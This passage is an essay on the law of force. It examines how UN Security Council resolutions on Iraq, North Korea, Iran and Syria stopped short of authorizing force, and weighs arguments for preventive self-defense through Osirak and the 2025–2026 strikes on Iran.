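In Resolution 678 of November 1990, the Council authorized war against Iraq, citing only "Chapter VII" and allowing states to use "all necessary means". The United States and Britain later used existing resolutions to justify their 2003 invasion of Iraq. After that, Russia and China had good reason to insist that the North Korea and Iran resolutions cite Article 41, which excludes armed force.

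The UN Security Council's verbatim record shows that when the Council adopted Resolution 1737, Russia's representative said it was important that the measures follow Article 41 and involve no use of force. The American delegate, Alejandro Wolff, called the same resolution a "Chapter VII text", according to the summary that Iran Watch reprinted in *Statements by National Governments Regarding the Unanimous Adoption* (2006). Both descriptions were accurate, and each government chose the one that suited it.

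The members compromised on the wording for North Korea. The Council acted "under Chapter VII" as a whole, which signaled the gravity of the matter, but took measures "under its Article 41", which covers only measures that don't involve armed force. A comment by RSIS (2006), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that the Council could authorize force but that China and Russia clearly would not support it.

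A second barrier appears near the end of these resolutions. In Resolution 1696, the UN Security Council underlined that "further decisions will be required" if additional measures proved necessary, and it repeated the clause in later sanctions resolutions on Iran. Resolution 1874 on North Korea contains the same clause, as the United Nations reported at the time. The clause counters the argument made over Iraq that one resolution's warnings could authorize war once the target had failed to comply. A government that wanted to attack North Korea or Iran would have to return to the Council, where it would face the veto.

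As a third barrier, the Council called on states in Resolution 1874 to inspect suspect North Korean cargo at sea, but only with the consent of the ship's flag state. If the flag state refuses, it must direct the ship to a convenient port for inspection. If it does neither, the navy seeking the inspection can only report the matter to the sanctions committee. Ports must also deny fuel to ships suspected of carrying banned goods.

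China in particular had insisted that the resolution not allow forcible boarding, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. Its ambassador, Zhang Yesui, told reporters that "under no circumstances should there be the use of force, or the threat" of it. North Korea had said it would treat attempts to board its ships as an act of war. In September 2017, the first American draft of another resolution would have let navies stop listed ships with "all necessary measures", but negotiators dropped the phrase.

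Resolution 1929 contains the most explicit statement about force in the series. Its preamble stresses that nothing in the resolution "compels States to take measures or actions exceeding the scope of this resolution", including the use or threat of force. "Compels" is an odd choice, because no government considering an air raid on Iran would have claimed that the Council required it to bomb. A lawyer could also point out that saying states have no duty to use force does not forbid them from using it. In practice, the clause reassured governments that they did not have to join another country's war. The resolution did not authorize force because the Council acted under Article 41 and used no words authorizing force.

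Resolution 1929 was also the first Iran sanctions resolution to divide the Council badly. It passed on 9 June 2010 by twelve votes to two, with Brazil and Turkey against and Lebanon abstaining (UN Security Council, *Resolution 1929 (2010)*). Brazil and Turkey had just negotiated their own nuclear fuel exchange deal with Tehran and wanted to give it a chance.

The Council did not describe any test, launch or enrichment plant as an armed attack, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression in any of the eight resolutions, and it did not invoke Article 51. It had used stronger language about North Korea in June 1950, when North Korean troops crossed into the South. The Council then noted an "armed attack" on the Republic of Korea, determined that this was a breach of the peace, and two days later recommended that members help to "repel the armed attack". The resolutions of 2006 to 2017 concern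 the same government, by then armed with nuclear weapons, but the Council placed its conduct in the lowest category of Article 39, a threat to the peace. The Council also took no position on whether states might defend themselves. That is a separate question under Article 51, and governments have argued about it in relation to the later strikes on Iran.

### The measures, from warnings to an oil cap

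The mildest measures were appeals. In Resolution 1696, the Council called on states, acting under their own laws, to "exercise vigilance" and keep from Iran anything that could help its enrichment or missile work, a request a government could satisfy with very little effort.

Resolution 1737 required Iran to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and all work on heavy water projects, including a research reactor of a type well suited to producing plutonium. The order covered research and development, so Iran could not comply by closing its enrichment plant while improving its centrifuges in a laboratory. Resolution 1718 was harsher, requiring North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and programs in a "complete, verifiable and irreversible manner", whereas the Council asked Iran only for a suspension, to make room for negotiations.

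The UN Security Council first forbade other states to supply sensitive goods. For Iran, it adopted the detailed lists that supplier countries already used for nuclear and missile exports, so it did not have to define dangerous technology itself. A catch-all clause also required each state to stop any unlisted item that the state determined would contribute to the forbidden work. For listed goods that remained lawful, the seller had to obtain the right to verify where and how the buyer used them, and had to notify the sanctions committee within ten days.

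The sanctions on Iran included exceptions that protected existing business, such as the light water reactor Russia was then completing at Bushehr. States could still supply equipment for such reactors, along with low-enriched uranium already built into fuel for them. The committee could also approve individual sales for food, farming or medicine.

The Council also tried to restrict knowledge. Resolution 1737 barred technical assistance and training connected with the prohibited goods. It called on states to prevent the specialized teaching of Iranians in subjects that would help the nuclear and missile programs, but did not order them to, presumably because few governments wanted to police university admissions. The resolution also limited the IAEA's technical cooperation with Iran to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, apart from work on light water reactors.

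Measures against individuals also combined rules with exceptions. Resolution 1737 required all states to freeze the assets of the people and companies named in its annex, including the commander of the Revolutionary Guard, and of those acting for them. States could still release frozen funds for food, rent, medicine, taxes and lawyers if they notified the committee and it did not object within five working days. For travel, states at first only had to report when a listed Iranian crossed a border. Resolution 1718, by contrast, imposed a travel ban on listed North Koreans from the start, and by 2010 the Council had extended one to the Iranian list.

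The UN Security Council banned sales of heavy weapons to North Korea earlier than to Iran. Resolution 1718 immediately prohibited sales of tanks, warships, combat aircraft and missiles to North Korea, along with luxury goods, a measure aimed at the ruling elite. In March 2007 the Council forbade Iran to export arms, but only called for "vigilance and restraint" from those selling heavy weapons to it. Resolution 1929 banned those sales three years later. It also forbade Iran to work on ballistic missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons or to invest in uranium mining abroad. It added 41 people and entities to the sanctions lists and set up a panel of up to eight experts, similar to the panel of up to seven that Resolution 1874 had created for North Korea.

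Up to this point the two sets of sanctions are comparable in kind. The absence of an express finding evidently did not stop the Council from placing wide and binding restrictions on Iran. The great difference arises in 2016 and 2017, when the Council went beyond the North Korean weapons program and moved against the country's economy as a whole, banning its exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles. Resolution 2397 then added the following:

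- Member states together may deliver no more than 500,000 barrels of refined oil products a year to North Korea, down from a limit of two million set three months before. They must report deliveries to the sanctions committee every thirty days.
- Crude oil deliveries may not exceed four million barrels, or 525,000 tons, a year.
- North Korea may not sell food, machinery, electrical equipment, timber or ships, and nobody may sell it industrial machinery, vehicles, iron or steel.
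- States had to send home, within 24 months, nearly all North Koreans earning income on their territory.
- States must seize ships in their ports if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the ships carried banned cargo.

The 500,000 barrels a year come to about three liters of refined fuel per person in a population of about 25 million. The Council also committed to cutting oil supplies further if North Korea tested another nuclear weapon or launched another intercontinental-range missile. Article 41 allows the Council to apply this much pressure without authorizing force.

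The Security Council never imposed an oil cap on Iran. The closest it came was in Resolution 1929, where it noted a "potential connection" between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear work. The United States and the European Union cut Iran's oil sales on their own authority.

From the beginning, the Iran sanctions also came with conditions for lifting them. In Resolution 1747, the UN Security Council undertook to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment under IAEA verification, and to end them once the agency's Board confirmed full compliance. In 2015 the Council agreed to different terms, under which Iran kept enriching within agreed limits. Resolution 2231 ended the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran once the IAEA had verified the first steps of the nuclear agreement, and replaced them with restrictions that expired after five years for arms, eight for missiles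 and ten for the rest.

The missile clause shows how much the language had softened. In 2010 the Council decided that Iran "shall not" undertake work on ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons. In 2015 it only "called upon" Iran not to work on missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering them, and Iran later argued that it had designed none of its missiles for that purpose. The stricter 2010 wording was to return if a party to the agreement complained of serious non-compliance and the Council did not vote within thirty days to keep the sanctions lifted. European governments began this procedure, known as snapback, in 2025, and China and Russia reject the result.

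## The case for leaving distant dangers to the Security Council

The Council did not authorize force in any of its resolutions on North Korea or Iran. A government that found the sanctions too weak therefore had to decide whether it could lawfully attack on its own. Many governments and lawyers hold that it could not, because a state may act alone only against an attack that has begun or is about to begin. On this view, only the Council may order or permit force against a danger that is real but distant.

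### The panel's argument

The best-known statement of this view is *A More Secure World*, the report that the UN's High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change published in December 2004. Secretary-General Kofi Annan had appointed the panel in 2003, after the American-led invasion of Iraq split the Council. Its sixteen members were former ministers, diplomats and officials, including a national of each of the five permanent members.

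The panel accepted that a threatened state may strike first if an attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. It wrote that the hard case is a threat that is "not imminent but still claimed to be real". Its example was a state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. This closely resembles the case of state A and its hidden plant.

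The panel gave B's side of the argument first. Some harms, such as a nuclear attack by terrorists, are so great that no one should wait until they are close. Acting early may also do less damage, since bombing a reactor after it has started up can spread radioactive fallout.

The panel said that if B has good arguments and good evidence for an attack, it should take them to the Council, which can authorize one. If the Council refuses, B will "by definition" still have time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and then to ask again. To anyone impatient with this, the panel replied that the world is full of perceived threats, and that a right of unilateral prevention would put the norm of non-intervention at too great a risk, because allowing one state to act this way would allow all states to do so.

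Suppose the law let state B bomb a plant in state A because A might build a weapon there and might then use it. A would have to fear a lawful air raid at any time. It could also point out that B's bombers already exist while its own bomb does not, so the same rule would let A strike first. Both sides of every rivalry would have this right, which would make each more dangerous to the other.

Defenders of the view can also argue that a distant threat is harder to judge than an attack in progress, which everyone can see. A prediction of what A will do in five years depends on secret intelligence and guesses about intentions, and B will interpret both in light of its own fears. If B has to persuade governments that have no quarrel with A, one of them will probably ask whether the evidence could mean something else. The panel treated credible evidence of both capability and "specific intent" as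 crucial to any preventive action.

The panel accepted preventive force in principle, and held that Chapter VII lets the Council approve "any coercive action at all", whether the threat is present, imminent or more distant. It thought "nightmare scenarios" involving terrorists, weapons of mass destruction and irresponsible states might justify force before a latent threat becomes imminent, and it wanted the Council to act earlier than it had in the past. To guide the Council, it proposed five tests: the seriousness of the threat, a proper purpose, last resort, proportional means, and a reasonable chance of success without consequences worse than those of inaction.

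Annan took up the scheme in March 2005 in his own report, *In Larger Freedom*. The Global Policy Forum reprinted its passages on force as *Excerpt of Kofi Annan's Report on UN Reform* (2005). Annan was blunter than the panel, writing that "Imminent threats are fully covered by Article 51" and that where threats are latent, the Charter gives the Council full authority to use force, "including preventively". He also asked the Council to adopt the tests in a resolution, which it has never done.

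Annan's first claim went beyond what governments agreed on, since some still read "if an armed attack occurs" literally. In the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005), heads of state and government did not address that question, but they reaffirmed that the Charter's provisions "are sufficient to address the full range of threats" and that the Council may mandate coercive action. According to ASIL's *International Law Aspects of the 2005 World Summit Outcome Document*, the leaders apparently meant that Chapter VII needs no amendment. They saw no need for a new right to act alone against a distant danger, though they did not say outright that a state may never do so.

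### Iraq, from the war over Kuwait to the last inspections

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council demanded its withdrawal the same day in Resolution 660. On 29 November, *Resolution 678 (1990)* gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to comply. If it did not, "Member States co-operating with the Government of Kuwait" could use "all necessary means" to uphold Resolution 660 and "all subsequent relevant resolutions" and to restore peace and security in the area. Twelve members voted in favor, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. By the end of February an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait.

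The Council first asked Iraq to disarm on 3 April 1991, in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons and of all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. It also had to place any nuclear material usable in weapons under the exclusive control of the IAEA. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held, and a new Special Commission could also inspect sites that Iraq had not declared.

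Two paragraphs near the end of that resolution became important twelve years later. In paragraph 33, the Council declared that a formal ceasefire between Iraq, Kuwait and "the Member States cooperating with Kuwait" would take effect once Iraq accepted the terms, which it did within days. In paragraph 34, the Council decided to remain seized of the matter, or keep the case open, and to take "such further steps as may be required".

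The inspectors and the sanctions achieved a good deal. Robin Cook, who resigned from the British cabinet over the 2003 war, said that containment had destroyed more weapons than the Gulf War had. But Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors and stopped cooperating with them in 1998, and international inspections ceased that December.

On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1441 (2002)*. In the preamble, it recognized the threat that Iraq's non-compliance and proliferation of weapons posed to international peace and security. The Council decided that Iraq was in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations but gave it "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had to admit inspectors to every site, including presidential palaces, and let them interview officials in private or abroad. If Iraq failed again, the inspectors would report to the Council, which would "convene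 immediately" to "consider the situation". The Council recalled that it had warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) summarizes how members understood the resolution they had voted for. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said that the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" with the use of force. The British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, said that any further breach would return to the Council for discussion. Syria's delegate said that his country had voted yes only after receiving assurances that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext to strike Iraq. Mexico's delegate insisted on "prior, explicit authorization". Negroponte added, however, that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution did not stop any member from defending itself or enforcing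 the relevant UN resolutions.

The Iraq Inquiry (2016), the British public inquiry chaired by John Chilcot, reported that by March 2003 Iraq was destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles, whose range exceeded the UN limit. The IAEA had concluded that Iraq had no significant nuclear program. The inspectors believed they were making progress, and they were preparing surveillance flights and interviews outside Iraq. Britain sought another resolution, but most Council members did not think it was time to end inspections and use force. On 17 March Britain and the United States announced that they would not put the resolution to a vote, and the invasion began three days later.

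### The revival argument

The British government failed to get a new authorization, so it relied on the old one. Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General, argued that Resolution 678 had allowed force both to free Kuwait and to restore peace in the area. He said Resolution 687 had suspended that authority without ending it, on condition that Iraq disarm. A material breach therefore revived the authority, and the Council had found one in Resolution 1441.

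The revival argument had some legal basis. Paragraph 33 of Resolution 687 names the coalition states as parties to the ceasefire, and "material breach" is a term from the law of treaties, according to ASIL's *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*. Under that law, one party's material breach can entitle the other to suspend the agreement. Goldsmith also had precedents, because the British government had already relied on revival to justify air strikes in January 1993 and December 1998. According to the Iraq Inquiry, one British government lawyer thought that the negotiators of Resolution 1441 had treated "material breach" and "serious consequences" as "code for authorising the use of force".

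Britain's own lawyers were divided. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the Foreign Office identified two readings of Resolution 1441. Under one, force needed a further Council decision, while under the other the Council had already authorized force conditionally and a discussion would be enough. In mid-January 2003 Goldsmith told Prime Minister Tony Blair that a further resolution was necessary. By 7 March he disagreed with lawyers who insisted on explicit authorization, according to the Inquiry's *Advice on the legal basis for military action*.

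Most international lawyers who wrote on the question rejected revival, and many thought the dispute over Resolution 1441 was beside the point. Mills and Trapp, in *Submission to the Iraq Inquiry*, observed that if an authorization cannot revive in principle, the correct reading of Resolution 1441 is irrelevant. Oxford Pro Bono Publico, a legal research group, found that the theory had "no sound legal basis". Two London barristers, Rabinder Singh and Charlotte Kilroy, had reached the same conclusion before the war began. MEED's *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq* (2003) printed their opinion that an attack without a new resolution would violate international law.

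The first difficulty is the wording of Resolution 678. The Council gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to implement "the above-mentioned resolutions", which could only be resolutions that already existed. The disarmament terms came eleven weeks after the deadline. Supporters of revival can answer that the phrase "all subsequent relevant resolutions" is looser, and that the Council repeated it in the preamble of Resolution 1441. But the Council also limited the authorization to states cooperating with Kuwait, which was free by the end of February 1991.

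A second difficulty is that the Council kept the decision on further steps for itself in paragraph 34 of Resolution 687. Iraq owed its disarmament to the Council, so it was for the Council to decide how to respond to a breach. If the coalition states had held a suspended right to go to war, any one of them could have invaded Iraq at any time in twelve years on its own assessment that Iraq was cheating. It is hard to believe that the Council meant to give them that power without saying so. When it promised "all necessary measures" in the same resolution, it did so to protect the border between Iraq and Kuwait.

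The precedents also give little support for military action without the Council's agreement. Air strikes over obstructed inspections are far smaller than an invasion to replace a government, and Russia and China condemned the strikes of December 1998. By March 2003, according to openDemocracy's *Was Britain's military action in Iraq legal*, at most four of the fifteen members favored military action. A government can hardly claim to be carrying out the Council's will when most members want it to wait.

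Some lawyers still defend the war. *International Law and the 2003 Campaign against Iraq* presents the American case and finds merit in it, but acknowledges that it lacks unanimous support. No international court has ruled on the war's legality. The Iraq Inquiry took no position on that question but found that Britain had undermined the Council's authority while claiming to uphold it.

Iraq turned out not to have the weapons, as the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, admitted in October 2004. This supports the point about evidence, because the members who asked for more inspections were protecting the one process that could have exposed the error. The Iraq Inquiry found that the British government never seriously examined the possibility that Iraq might have disarmed. The support is limited, though, because several of the members who wanted more inspections also suspected that Iraq was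 hiding something. Iraq had also let the inspectors back in while the United States was openly preparing to invade, so the governments that later abandoned the Council's procedure probably contributed to its success.

### Syria and Resolution 2118

In August 2013 a sarin attack on the suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States prepared air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, proposed instead that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria agreed. On 27 September the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, approved special procedures for destroying them. The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118 that evening.

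The Council determined that the use of chemical weapons anywhere is a threat to international peace and security, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria, which was set up to remove the country's stockpile. In *Resolution 2118 (2013)* it also decided that Syria "shall not use, develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons" and must comply with the OPCW's decision. The Council did not act under Chapter VII, but said it would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply. The orders were still binding under Article 25. In the Iran resolutions, by contrast, the Council used Chapter VII without expressly finding a threat.

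Syria's first shipment of chemicals left the port of Latakia in January 2014 and the last on 23 June, more than four months behind schedule. American specialists aboard the Cape Ray destroyed 600 metric tons of the most dangerous chemicals in 42 days. When the joint mission closed in September 2014, Syria still had to destroy 12 production facilities. In January 2016, after an American company had treated the last 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride in Texas, the OPCW announced that all the declared weapons had been destroyed. The Jordan Times reported that a total of 1,300 metric tons had been removed from Syria.

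That figure covers only what Syria declared. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in March 2017, so Syria had either hidden some of its sarin or made more. They also concluded that the air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018. In August 2021 a UN disarmament official told the Council that questions about the program remained open, according to Global Issues' *Work still remains on Syria chemical weapons destruction, Security Council hears* (2021). Syria had also reported that an attack on a military site had destroyed two chlorine cylinders from Douma, which inspectors had a mandate to remove. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. In January 2026 work to eliminate "remnants" of the program was still under way, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation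 on chemical weapons destruction* (2026).

The Council never imposed the Chapter VII measures it had threatened in Resolution 2118. Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in February 2017. The United States bombed a Syrian air base that April, and a year later it struck again with Britain and France, each time without the Council's authorization. Britain's published legal justification for the 2018 strikes was humanitarian intervention, a disputed exception to Article 2(4), and it did not claim that Resolution 2118 had authorized them.

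The removal was still a considerable success. The strikes planned in 2013 would probably have left most of the 1,300 tons in place, and bombing the depots could have released nerve agent. But Syria gave up the stockpile while American forces were preparing to attack, and Article 2(4) prohibits threatening force as well as using it. As in Iraq, the Council's method probably worked better because a government had threatened to act without the Council.

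### Why a finding is not an authorization

The Council described Iraq's conduct as a threat to international peace in Resolution 1441 (2002), and did the same for the use of chemical weapons in Resolution 2118 (2013). Neither finding permitted any state to attack, and neither resolution contains a permission like the one in Resolution 678. There the Council used the word "authorizes", said which states could act and for what purpose, and set a date before which they had to hold back.

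The Charter separates a finding under Article 39 from a decision to use force. If the finding were enough for the Council to use force, the further judgment that Article 42 requires would have no purpose.

A government that stretches a Security Council finding into permission to use force also makes the next finding harder to obtain, even when it wants only sanctions. Syria voted for Resolution 1441 on Iraq because it had received assurances that the resolution would not be used to justify an attack, and France, Russia and China each welcomed or stressed the absence of "automaticity" in the use of force. Those governments would probably have refused to find Iraq in "material breach" if they had believed that the finding would let others invade. After 2003, Russia and China insisted that the resolutions on North Korea and Iran cite Article 41, which covers measures short of force.

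### The objection that the Council is paralyzed

Critics reply that the Council may never authorize force. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) notes that the Council, including the United States, strongly condemned Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq, but argues that the barrier to preventive force has fallen since the Cold War. It attributes this partly to the Council's failure to respond effectively in Bosnia and Rwanda, which helped make humanitarian intervention respectable. Later vetoes over Syria, Iran and North Korea have strengthened the critics' complaint.

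The panel conceded much of this. It wrote that during the UN's first 44 years, states had used force in breach of the Charter "literally hundreds of times" while the Council was paralyzed. Even after the Cold War, the Council's decisions had often been inconsistent and unpersuasive. But the panel argued that expectations of legal compliance had risen, and that the Council's weakness was a reason to reform it from within. It concluded that the task "is not to find alternatives to the Security Council" but to make it work better.

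This answers the legal objection well enough. The founders gave five states a veto knowing that they would use it, so a blocked resolution is an outcome that members accepted when they joined. Not every failure of the Council shows that states need a right to act alone, either. The Council failed to rescue Rwanda in 1994 because governments did not want to send troops. No veto stopped it, and a wider right of self-defense would not have changed those governments' minds.

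The panel's reply has aged badly as a promise that the Council will deal with distant dangers. Governments have not enlarged the Council or adopted the five tests, and the panel itself saw no practical way to remove the veto. The reply then depends on the claim that a state the Council refuses "by definition" still has time, which confuses the date the danger arrives with the last date on which force could prevent it. A's first bomb may be five years away, but if A moves its centrifuges under a mountain next month, B's last chance to destroy them is this month. After that, B has less leverage in persuasion and negotiation and has to rely mainly on deterrence and containment. Those have worked tolerably well between nuclear-armed governments, but they offer much less against a danger that no government controls, because there is nobody to deter.

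## The case for self-defense when the Council does not act

Suppose a permanent member has vetoed every resolution on A's plant, and A will finish moving its centrifuges underground within weeks. Some governments and lawyers would let B attack now, even though A has no bomb.

Their best argument begins with the word "inherent" in Article 51. States had a right of self-defense before 1945, and the Charter provides that nothing in it shall impair that right. Because B's right did not come from the Council, B does not lose it when the Council fails to agree. Governments also accepted the ban on force as part of a bargain in which the Council would deal with dangers on their behalf. If the Council leaves B unprotected, B can fairly say that it kept its side of the bargain without getting protection in return.

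The next issue is imminence. The classic test comes from the *Caroline*, a ship that supplied rebels in Canada until a British force crossed into the United States and destroyed it in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". Supporters of a wider right of self-defense say this is really a test of necessity, because a state normally has other ways to prevent an attack that is far off and loses little by waiting. With a weapons program, as with A's centrifuges, a state that waits may lose its last chance to prevent an attack.

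Some lawyers treat an attack as imminent when the victim has reached its "last window of opportunity" to avert it. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, calls this the "contextual" understanding of imminence. The older "temporal" understanding requires an attack that is already on its way.

In its careful form, the view lets B use force only if it has strong evidence that A wants the weapon and means to use it on B. B would also have to try diplomacy and the Council first, confine its attack to the plant, and report what it had done. The High-level Panel warned that allowing one state to act means allowing all of them. That warning is weaker against a rule with so many conditions, but it still has some force because B would be the first judge of whether it had met them.

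### Osirak and Resolution 487

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was helping Iraq to build near Baghdad. Five days later Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, told the UN Security Council that the attack was an "elementary act of self-preservation" and an exercise of the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

Blum's evidence was mostly about the fuel. He said Iraq had insisted on uranium enriched to 93 percent, which normally only much smaller research reactors used, and had refused the lower grade that its supplier offered in 1979. Iraq had received twelve kilograms and was due to receive about 24 more, which together would be enough for a bomb. The reactor would start by the beginning of September at the latest. Israel also argued that bombing a working reactor would have spread radioactive fallout, so that summer was its last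 chance to strike.

He added that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948, and so could not claim the privileges of war while demanding that Israel observe the law of peace.

The Council had never made a finding on the reactor, so Blum could only complain that it had done nothing. In March 1980 he had written to the Secretary-General about an Iraqi declaration that committed the country to all-out war against Israel, and he said the Council was "unmoved". This is an early version of the blocked-Council argument, though writing a letter about a declaration is not the same as asking the Council to deal with a reactor.

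Iraq replied that it, unlike Israel, had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that IAEA inspectors had accounted for all its nuclear material in January. Uganda's delegate, Olara Otunnu, gave the fullest legal answer at the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981). He pointed out that Israel's prime minister and its air force commander had both described months of planning and rehearsal, which did not seem to fit "no moment for deliberation". He also argued that having a nuclear research center was not an armed attack on a country some 1,000 kilometers away. He could not recall the Council ever accepting a self-defense plea when no armed attack had come first.

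The argument about the rehearsals is weaker than it sounds, since a government sure that this was its last chance would still rehearse. The argument that there had been no attack is much harder to answer. French engineers had worked at the site, and one died in the raid. France added that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb and that a government wanting one would buy centrifuges. Ireland's delegate told the Security Council that Israel was entitled to be concerned about its security, but he called its claim of a right to carry out such a raid again "deeply worrying".

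On 19 June all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The Council strongly condemned Israel's attack on the Iraqi reactor as a "clear violation of the Charter", called on Israel not to repeat it, and considered Iraq entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to IAEA safeguards. The preamble mentions the "danger to international peace and security" created by the air raid, but the Council did not describe the reactor as a danger.

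The Council imposed no sanctions on Israel for its raid on the Iraqi reactor, although Iraq and Uganda had asked for them under Chapter VII. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government considered the raid unlawful solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. A state that had exhausted them could therefore hope for a different American vote. Most other delegations objected to striking first at a reactor at all.

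Later events have not settled whether Israel's raid worked. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons program in the 1980s, which Israel's supporters took as proof that Saddam Hussein had wanted a bomb all along. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that the raid drove him to start that program in earnest.

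### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military commanders on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and on a nuclear complex at Isfahan.

The attackers had a better case than Israel did in 1981. The IAEA's Board of Governors had declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before the first strikes. Iran had accumulated about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needed little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, and had fired missiles directly at Israel twice in 2024.

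Israel and the United States each made two arguments that do not fit together very well. According to D'Alessandra, both seemed to claim a last window of opportunity, and both also referred to an armed conflict already under way. Israel relied on that conflict in an August 2025 letter to the Council, and the American letter of June also mentioned an ongoing conflict. The United States added that it was acting in collective self-defense of Israel.

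If a war already exists, a government does not need to show that a new attack is imminent, and the nuclear plants are targets in that war. If it argues instead that it is acting in the last window of opportunity to prevent an attack, it concedes that the attack has yet to come. B has never exchanged fire with A, so only the last-window argument would help it. International lawyers disagreed about whether the facts of June 2025 met even the looser last-window standard.

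Governments were also divided. The G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Russia, China and many Arab and Muslim states condemned the attacks. The Council held emergency meetings but adopted nothing, although Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft calling for a ceasefire. The United States, which had been willing to condemn Israel in 1981, was now fighting beside it and could have vetoed any criticism. The fighting stopped after about twelve days because President Donald Trump announced a ceasefire.

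### The campaign of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, and the first strikes killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, defended the operation before the Council that day and in an Article 51 letter on 10 March. According to D'Alessandra, he cited Iran's long hostility to the United States, its involvement in terrorism and its nuclear ambitions, and described them as "ongoing attacks" within an existing armed conflict. The letter also invoked the collective self-defense of Israel.

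Each part of this was harder to defend than it had been eight months earlier. The United States and Iran had not been fighting before 28 February, and Trump had said that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. Two Israeli scholars, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, had treated the imminence of the nuclear threat as important in judging the first operation. They now wrote that the threat had become less imminent because the program had been "rolled back". They also noted the June 2025 ceasefire, which made it harder for Israel to say that the old war had simply continued.

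On 2 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio offered another justification, which he later retracted. He said Israel was going to attack Iran anyway and Iran would then strike American forces, so the United States struck first. The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich calls this kind of argument "double preemption" and rejects it where the government making it helped with the first attack or could have talked its ally out of it. The United States had supplied intelligence for the strike on Khamenei.

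D'Alessandra concludes that the American attack was unlawful unless evidence emerges that Iran was about to attack. She finds no such evidence, and the director of national intelligence had testified that Iran "could begin to develop" intercontinental missiles before 2035 if it chose to.

Many American allies refused to let the United States launch attacks from bases on their territory. By the end of March, 22 countries had agreed to escort oil tankers once the fighting ended, or to lend bases for defensive operations. They cited the collective self-defense of the Gulf states, which had not joined the war but had been bombed by Iran in retaliation. These governments were willing to help against an armed attack that had already happened, but not against a danger that Washington said was growing.

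A wider right of self-defense still had some support. Some allies sympathized with the complaint that international law offered no good way to deal with Iran, though they later criticized the campaign as inconsistent with that law. A few scholars took the rather muted criticism as a sign that governments might come to accept a right of "self-preservation" against existential threats. That reading seems generous, because a government can keep quiet out of fear of Washington or dislike of Tehran, and customary law changes only when states act in a certain way because they believe the law allows it.

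The Council had not authorized the campaign, and the United States could veto any resolution condemning it.

### What a Council finding would prove

The Council's own record played little part in the legal case for any of the three attacks, although it might seem more persuasive than the attacker's own intelligence reports because governments with different interests agreed on it. The Council had made no finding against Iraq in 1981. The Iran resolutions contained no express finding either, and they had lapsed by June 2025. Washington regarded them as back in force by 2026, but none of the justifications that D'Alessandra reports rests on them.

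The Council did make express findings about North Korea, but nobody has bombed it, presumably because it can hit back.

If Israel or the United States had relied on a Council finding, critics would have replied that it did not establish a right to self-defense. Self-defense under Article 51 depends on an armed attack, but the Council can make a finding under Article 39 without one. If anything, when the Council chooses "threat to the peace" over "breach of the peace" or "act of aggression", it indicates that nobody has attacked yet.

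A finding could still help B show that self-defense was necessary. If A has defied a series of resolutions, that is good evidence that B tried other means and that they failed, so Kirkpatrick's objection to the Osirak raid would not apply. But necessity only limits what a state may do once it has the right to self-defense, so this evidence would matter only if B could first show an actual or imminent armed attack.

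Relying on the Council's record also carries a risk for B. If B points to years of sanctions, A can answer that the Council has taken the necessary measures and that B's right of self-defense has therefore ended. B would have to reply that measures that failed were not the "necessary" ones. This reading is reasonable, and most lawyers would accept it if A had already invaded. Without an attack, it would mean that B may overrule the Council whenever B thinks the sanctions are too weak.

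### Why a training run is hard to call an armed attack

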